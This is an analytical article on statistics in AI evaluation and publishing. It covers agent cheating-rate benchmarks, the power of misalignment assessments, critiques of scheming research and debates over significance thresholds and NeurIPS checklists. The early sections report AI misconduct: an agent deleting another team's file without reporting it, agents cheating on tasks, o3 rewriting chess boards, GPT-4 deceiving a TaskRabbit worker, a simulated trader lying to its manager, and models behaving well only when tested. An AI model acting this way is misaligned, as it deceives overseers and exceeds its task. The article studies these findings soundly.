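In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

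OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

An average over so few scenarios can hide very different kinds of behaviour. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in a fifth of runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24. An average of 4% could come from a model that occasionally cheats anywhere, or from one that always cheats in one scenario. If the 25 scenarios are a sample of the situations agents encounter, the standard error of the average is very different in the two cases:

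| How the 4% arises | 5 runs per scenario | 100 runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Always cheats in one scenario, never in the others | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

For the second model, only more scenarios would help, not more runs. Groups of related benchmark questions pose the same problem, which clustered standard errors are meant to handle.

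Under the 3/n bound, a model that never cheats in any of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in more than a tenth of similar ones (the exact limit is 11%). Here n is 25, however many times Gray Swan ran each scenario. If scenarios in the same environment tend to give the same result, n is closer to 11 and the limit rises to 24%.

Faisal gives a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. This is narrow enough to distinguish Opus 5.5 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but leaves its rank against Gemini 4 Neon uncertain. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Gemini 4 Neon scenario by scenario would be more precise, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment.

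Cheating rates also depend on the kind of task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that the rate for the older GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that cheating can also cause a false alarm, because a model may seem to have a dangerous ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

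### Would the assessment have noticed?

AI companies combine many such tests into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The grounds include experience with earlier models, how the models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour.

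METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

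That doubt concerns power, the chance of detecting a real problem, although the report isn't a significance test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and an assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment detects a real problem 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to 2.2%. If it detects one 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.2%, so the company has learned little.

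Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models, so their review is better evidence about the quality of the report's argument than about the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Evaluators can measure the power of an assessment by training a copy of the model to have a hidden flaw, giving it to assessors who don't know what the flaw is, and counting how often they find it. This works only if natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would be harder to catch, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report.

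### The case against the alarm

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are concerned about false alarms, whereas the worry so far has been that evaluators miss real dangers. They work at the same British institute that found cheating in all its capability tests. They examine claims that AI models "scheme", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

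They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers wrote down the most impressive examples without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee could use language. He recorded and counted every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after he found that much of the signing looked like a quasi-random string of requests for food.

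Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming, starting with reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, or that the full transcript isn't public.

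The second fault is weak controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The result doesn't show whether the model was hiding its abilities or just following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating, but the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

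They also object to the implicit null hypothesis that a well-aligned model behaves perfectly. Models make random mistakes, so any large test will reject it. They raise this objection to a study in which models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and ask how often that would happen by chance. But their essay describes the study's result inconsistently. In one passage, models omit the hint in 20–30% of cases, while in another they mention it in only 20–30%. If the second figure is right, models usually omit the hint, and random error is a poor explanation for that.

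The third criticism is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals within a sinister story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an innocuous version with the same structure, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two. Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to language that treats a model's output as evidence of beliefs and intentions. One paper uses "pretending" 137 times to describe a model's behavior.

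These are good reasons to doubt statements about how often models scheme, or why, but weaker reasons to doubt that a model can scheme at all. The study of a simulated stock trader that lied to its manager about insider trading was presented as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice. One verified case refutes the belief that a model never does something, without the need for a p-value or control group.

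An existence proof establishes very little about frequency. One case in 300 independent runs gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so the highest plausible rate is about 200 times the lowest. If the number of runs is unknown, one case gives no rate at all. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents, which it describes as "reports, not verified events". It rates 3.4% of them as severe, but that is a share of complaints, not of uses. An existence proof also applies only to the conditions of the experiment. A model that lies in a story written to make lying attractive might never lie when used for real work.

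Researchers who write such stories can reply that they are running a stress test, much as engineers crash cars into walls to see what fails. This is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake the failure rate in the test for the rate in ordinary use.

More recent evidence answers some of the objections. Vaid's experiments were preregistered and had control groups, and some changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The July attack on Hugging Face had a real victim, so nobody can dismiss it as role play. Neither the experiments nor the attack shows scheming in the full sense. An agent that copies a cheat may be using forbidden means to pursue the goal it was given, a high score, and the criticism about theory still applies to anyone who infers a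 hidden agenda from that.

### What the two errors cost

The two sides disagree partly about whether it is worse to miss a danger, which could be catastrophic, or to raise a false alarm, which can delay a useful model. The history of ape language research suggests that repeated false alarms can also make people ignore a real one.

The best significance threshold depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. For example, suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous behaviour that shifts the test result by 2.5 standard errors. The last three columns give the total harm, counting each false alarm as 1.

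| Threshold | Dangers missed | False alarms | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 450 | 451 | 456 | **512** |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 180 | 185 | **229** | 666 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 241 | 2,008 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 9 | **52** | 440 | 4,318 |
| 0.001 | 72 | 0.9 | 73 | 723 | 7,226 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best significance threshold is about 0.017. It rises to about 0.11 if a miss is ten times as bad, and to about 0.39 if a miss is a hundred times as bad. The customary 0.05 is not the best in any of these cases. In general, if a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + C).

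High stakes don't always justify a lenient threshold, because the best threshold also depends on how common the danger is. If only 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 0.015, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. Someone who thinks scheming would be terrible but very rare can therefore still ask for strong evidence of it.

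More data eases this trade-off, as it does in the search for internal features. With four times as many independent runs and a threshold of 0.01, evaluators would miss an average of about 0.4 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 43, with the same nine false alarms. But a trial that occupies 153 people for eight weeks is much harder to enlarge than a test that only requires running a model.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. Running further tests does far less harm than withholding a model, so it needs less evidence. Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The two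 judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

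## Conference rules on error bars and the dispute over fixed thresholds

A conference has to set one rule for thousands of papers, from mathematical proofs to experiments with robots, while a developer testing its own model can decide how much evidence it needs before acting. The best-known rule in machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Every submission must include a checklist of 16 questions, and the seventh concerns statistical significance.

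Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) print the current version of the rule at the end of *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to whether their paper has properly defined error bars or other suitable evidence of statistical significance, and add a short justification. To answer yes, they need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. The guidelines also tell authors to explain which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them and under what assumptions, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

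The rule concerns disclosure and sets no p-value that a result must reach, so authors can answer yes even if their new method beats the old one with p = 0.6. It also sets no minimum number of runs, and the guidelines for this question don't mention corrections for multiple comparisons. The related *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* does require authors to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

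Authors may show error bars of one standard error as long as they label them. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI labs nearly always use this length when they show error bars. The length matters because many readers judge a difference by whether the bars overlap. If two independent scores have equally long bars that just touch, the difference has p = 0.16 when the bars extend one standard error on each side, and p = 0.006 when they are 95% confidence intervals.

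### How the question grew

The question about error bars goes back to a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS made compulsory in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, analysed the answers. Authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so at least a quarter of all submissions were not mainly theoretical but still had error bars marked as not applicable.

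Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. Pineau and colleagues did not settle how accurate the answers were, but their figures on code provide some evidence. For about 40% of submissions, authors reported supplying code, and reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code.

In 2021 the conference's program chairs combined these questions with others on ethics and limitations. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wanted to place "minimal burden on authors" and told reviewers to reward honesty about limitations. Authors only had to state whether they had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. In 2022 NeurIPS issued guidance that accepted confidence intervals and significance tests as alternatives, and let authors answer no if error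 bars would take too much computation. The question first mentioned statistical significance in 2023, and detailed guidelines on calculating error bars followed in 2024. That year researchers also tested a language model that helped authors fill in the checklist (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024).

Answering "no" still doesn't usually lead to rejection, according to the instructions printed in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). The exemption for computing cost is reasonable for a small university group, but it also covers the largest training runs, where a lucky result is hardest to detect because researchers seldom repeat them.

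### What authors answer and what they do

Papers have wide latitude in how they answer the question. *SHARP* (2025), which presents a method for generating practice problems for reasoning models, answered no. It justified this by stating that its main tables contain no error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, but gave no reason for leaving them out.

*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for research on AI agents, also has no error bars for one of its analyses. The researchers had regraded stored outputs by fixed rules, so a second pass would give identical numbers. This is a good reason to omit error bars for a claim about only those outputs, but a claim about how the agents would score on other runs or tasks would still need them.

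Kim and colleagues answered yes. They calculated 95% bootstrap intervals and called a difference significant if its interval excluded zero, which amounts to a threshold of 0.05 that the conference never required. In one of their tests, a model wrote ten programs for each of 50 tasks. A reader can't tell from their answer whether the resampling kept the ten programs for each task together. If it didn't, the intervals could be far too narrow, as with MGSM's translated problems.

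Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then coded each article. Only 16.0%, about 71 articles, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that the creators of a benchmark report its size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

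The 16% figure is rough because most articles had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the categorical questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It can't show whether the checklist works, because it covers articles only up to 2024, the year of the detailed NeurIPS guidelines, and only one of its six conferences was NeurIPS. Arawjo was still citing the 16% figure in September 2026.

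NeurIPS also hosted a more demanding format, preregistration workshops, in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted a hypothesis and an experimental plan without results. Reviewers judged the plan, and researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments. Because reviewers decide before they see any result, researchers have less reason to search for a significant one, and a null result doesn't count against them. The workshops showed that some machine-learning researchers are willing to work this way, but there was no comparison group to show that the resulting papers were more reliable. Reviewers also couldn't check whether researchers had already run the experiments in private.

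### Stricter, justified or none

Checklists of this kind leave the reader to decide whether a reported difference is convincing. Suppose a new version of a model beats the old one by 2.0 points on a benchmark, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The p-value is 0.012, which is significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers in other sciences have proposed three alternatives to that threshold, and each would treat this result differently.

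In *Redefine statistical significance* (2018), Benjamin, Berger and 70 other researchers proposed lowering the default threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They would call results between the two, such as the 2-point gain, "suggestive". Their main argument is that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. For a broad class of possible effects, a result with p = 0.05 is at most about 2.5 times as probable if there is a real effect as if there is none. For p = 0.005, the maximum is about 14. If one tested hypothesis in ten is true, a finding with p = 0.05 has at most a 21% chance of being real, and one with p = 0.005 has at most a 61% chance.

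The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, shows the benefit and the cost. With a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the share of accepted findings that are true rises from 64% to 92%. But researchers who collect no extra data find only 50 of the true effects instead of 80. Restoring the original 80% power takes about 70% more data. For AI papers, the minimum requirements would change like this:

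| What the researchers need | At 0.05 | At 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to detect a 3-point gap, one answer each | 3,630 | 6,160 |
| Questions to detect a 15-point gap, one answer each | 145 | 250 |
| Problems that separate two models, if one model solves all of them and the other none | 6 | 9 |
| Training runs per method, if every new run beats every old one | 4 | 6 |
| Random networks that a trained network must beat | 19 | 199 |

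The first two rows use Miller's formula with 80% power and the same assumptions as before. The row on training runs uses a test that shuffles the runs between the two methods. With five runs each, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. A t-test can give a smaller p-value from fewer runs, but only by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, five runs per method could never pass at 0.005, and many papers have fewer than five.

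Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues replied in *Justify your alpha* (2018), rejecting a universal significance threshold (alpha). They wanted researchers to choose and defend a threshold for each study, along with the rest of the design. They also worried that larger samples would leave less money for replication. If every study needs 70% more data, a fixed budget covers about 41% fewer studies.

Under this approach, the verdict on the 2-point gain depends on what someone will do with the result. A developer choosing between two versions that cost the same to run loses little by picking the wrong one, so a threshold of 0.2 may be strict enough. A researcher who tells everyone to switch to an expensive training method should need much stronger evidence. Safety evaluators would also have to weigh the harm of missing a danger against that of raising a false alarm. But an author who has already seen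 p = 0.012 can find a reason to set the threshold at 0.02. Authors therefore have to record the threshold before they see the results, and reviewers have to judge a separate justification for every paper.

McShane, Gal, Andrew Gelman and colleagues went further in *Abandon statistical significance* (2019), proposing to drop thresholds as the default way to decide which findings count. They would treat the p-value as one piece of evidence alongside earlier studies, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and costs and benefits. Under this approach, an AI paper would report, for example, a gain of 2.0 points with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6, include the other comparisons, and leave out the word "significant".

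A strong reason for this view is that any threshold exaggerates the effects that pass it. If studies have 80% power to detect an effect at a threshold of 0.05, and researchers publish only the significant results, the published estimates of the effect will be about 13% too large on average. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same amount of data, they will be about 29% too large. Larger samples would reduce the exaggeration, but many AI researchers would have to apply the stricter threshold to the benchmarks they already have.

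Abandoning thresholds leaves more to reviewers' judgment, which is inconsistent. Pineau and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which two groups reviewed the same tenth of NeurIPS submissions. The groups disagreed on 57% of the papers on the accepted list. Readers also tend to reintroduce the threshold by checking whether an interval includes zero. Arawjo puts intervals and effect sizes first in a software package for evaluations, but keeps p-values because many journals, conferences and researchers expect them.

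The disagreement is partly about what probability is for. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a talk given at an AI ethics conference, describes a long-running debate over whether probability should control error rates or express belief. The main argument for a threshold of 0.005 is about what to believe after seeing one result. A threshold justified in advance is mainly a way to control how often researchers make each kind of mistake, so it needn't be 0.005.

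### The case against the gate

Ben Recht, who led the ImageNet retest and has since become one of the sharpest critics of the NeurIPS question, likes none of these proposals. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) describes statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval". He understands why regulators require tests before they approve a drug, but points out that nobody has shown that the guidelines improve NeurIPS papers.

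Pineau and colleagues conceded that they had no conclusive evidence that the 2019 program improved papers. They cited medicine, where a checklist made reports of clinical trials more complete. More complete reports help readers find weak results, but the results can still be false.

Recht also makes a more ambitious argument from history, that the big ideas of the past 15 years, such as larger image networks and the attention mechanism in language models, came from a sense of "this feels right". In a follow-up, *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht adds that nothing would have been built if the field had followed classical statistics, and agrees with an online commenter that mandatory significance testing is "a fast way to stifle progress".

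Exploration does need this freedom. A researcher with a half-formed idea learns more from ten quick experiments than from one experiment repeated ten times, and if significance were required at every step, researchers would abandon ideas before working out how to make them succeed. But few advocates of statistical testing want such a rule. The history is also biased towards Recht's side, because people remember the hunches that worked. The refinements of reinforcement learning that failed to beat the plain method after twelve seeds had presumably seemed promising too.

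Large effects are a weaker argument against fixed thresholds than they seem. Detecting an expected 15-point improvement takes only about 145 questions at the 0.05 threshold and 250 at 0.005. A strict threshold is a serious burden mainly for small effects, which are also the ones that chance can produce. It is a burden for large effects too when each observation is a very expensive training run.

Recht also thinks small benchmarks make statistics pointless. Recht's advice for a benchmark of 15 questions is "Just look at the answers!", since a machine that solves even one hard problem is interesting. Arawjo starts from the opposite view but ends up with nearly the same practice, because the software doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Looking at the answers is enough to establish that a model can solve a certain problem, but not that a model that solved 9 problems is better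 than one that solved 7.

Recht's most convincing objection is that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. The bug in DeepSpeed weakened the baseline in many papers, and running more seeds would not have exposed it. Recht would replace the statistical rules with a single requirement that authors be open about their code, data and models. He finds it absurd that they must explain their normal approximations but may keep their code private.

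Sharing code helps only if someone examines it. In 2019, reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the total. Other researchers may study the code later, so these figures understate its value. But readers can't tell from the code alone whether a 2-point gain was luck, and running it again may cost too much. Error bars and open code help catch different mistakes, so a conference has little reason to choose between them.

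Jessica Hullman (2025), whose *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* prompted Recht's follow-up, shares some of these doubts. Hullman worries that more statistics could make weak research look rigorous, and does not think significance tests are the answer. But papers routinely conclude from a few comparisons that a new method should replace everything before it, and Hullman asks what would remedy this if not better reporting of uncertainty.

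Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agrees with Recht about the checklist but disagrees about the value of statistics. Gelman calls the checklist "ridiculously detailed" and its focus on significance and error bars a bad idea, but argues that "a stupid checklist is a sign of a stupid checklist", not evidence that statistics has nothing to offer. Gelman finds preregistration valuable but wouldn't require it. Figures on code sharing give some support for encouraging a practice without requiring it. Under a policy that expected code but didn't require it, the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019.

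A fixed threshold also encourages researchers to try more seeds, benchmarks or settings until they get p < 0.05, and those who fail may never publish. Recht considers the harm from such searching "wildly overstated", because machine learning has reused its test sets for decades and still made progress. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies support this view for large test sets. They provide little evidence about small benchmarks or flexible searches, and the agent that found something significant in 98% of datasets with no effects suggests the harm can be severe. Lowering the threshold would make such a search harder, but it would also leave more null results unpublished. Publishing a list of everything the researchers tried addresses both problems.

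### Who decides what is exploratory

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for statistical safeguards but partly concedes the argument for freedom. It exempts exploratory work from its demands because the purpose of that work is "to generate hypotheses rather than to test them". Claims that go beyond exploration would still need a stated scope, an uncertainty estimate and a comparison with a suitable null model. In response to researchers who expect better interpretability methods, rather than statistics, to fix the field's failures, the paper argues that many of the improvements so far were statistical remedies introduced one case at a time, including random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be.

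According to the paper, several checks, such as randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels, take at most one extra run of the model over the data. A bootstrap can reuse activity the researcher has already stored.

The simplest checks, such as shuffling the labels, take little compute, but a probe on a BERT with random weights would pass that check. Comparing the result with those from fully random networks is a better test, but it requires repeating the whole method on each network. For a probe, this still takes little compute. But if each sparse autoencoder takes an hour to train, 20 random networks take 20 hours on one processor, and the 199 needed for a threshold of 0.005 take more than eight days.

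The natural compromise is to label each piece of work as exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory work, researchers may search however they like, but they present what they find as a hypothesis and disclose how they searched. In confirmatory work, they fix the hypothesis and the analysis in advance, use fresh data and correct for the number of tests. A single paper can contain both if the researchers split their sample.

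NeurIPS introduced something similar in its 2026 reviewing guidelines, though for a broader purpose. Authors assign their paper to one of five types, and reviewers judge it by the standards for that type. One type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for highly original ideas that are too large to validate in a single paper. NeurIPS still requires strong support for the claims in these papers and sets a high bar for novelty. Another type is for negative results, but these have to be surprising and important. An ordinary idea that failed would probably not meet that standard, so most null results would remain unpublished. Unlike the preregistration workshops, none of the five types lets authors submit a plan before they have results.

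Any such scheme is vulnerable because the authors choose the label. At NeurIPS, neither they nor the reviewers can change it after submission. Authors can avoid strict tests by calling their work exploratory if exploratory papers are as prestigious as confirmatory ones, but if they are less prestigious, authors have a reason to present a lucky discovery as a prediction. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't easily tell whether a result was predicted or found by luck.

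A conference could reduce the problem by requiring a public, dated plan for the label. Researchers can run an AI model in private before they file the plan, so the date is much better evidence that the plan came before the results if the plan names a model or test set that didn't exist yet, as in the protocol of preregistering for the next language model.

Reviewers can also judge a study by what it claims, regardless of how it is labeled. If authors describe their search as exploratory but state in the abstract that they have found the feature responsible for flattery, they are making a confirmatory claim. A reviewer can then ask for a test on new prompts, which may take an afternoon for an open model.
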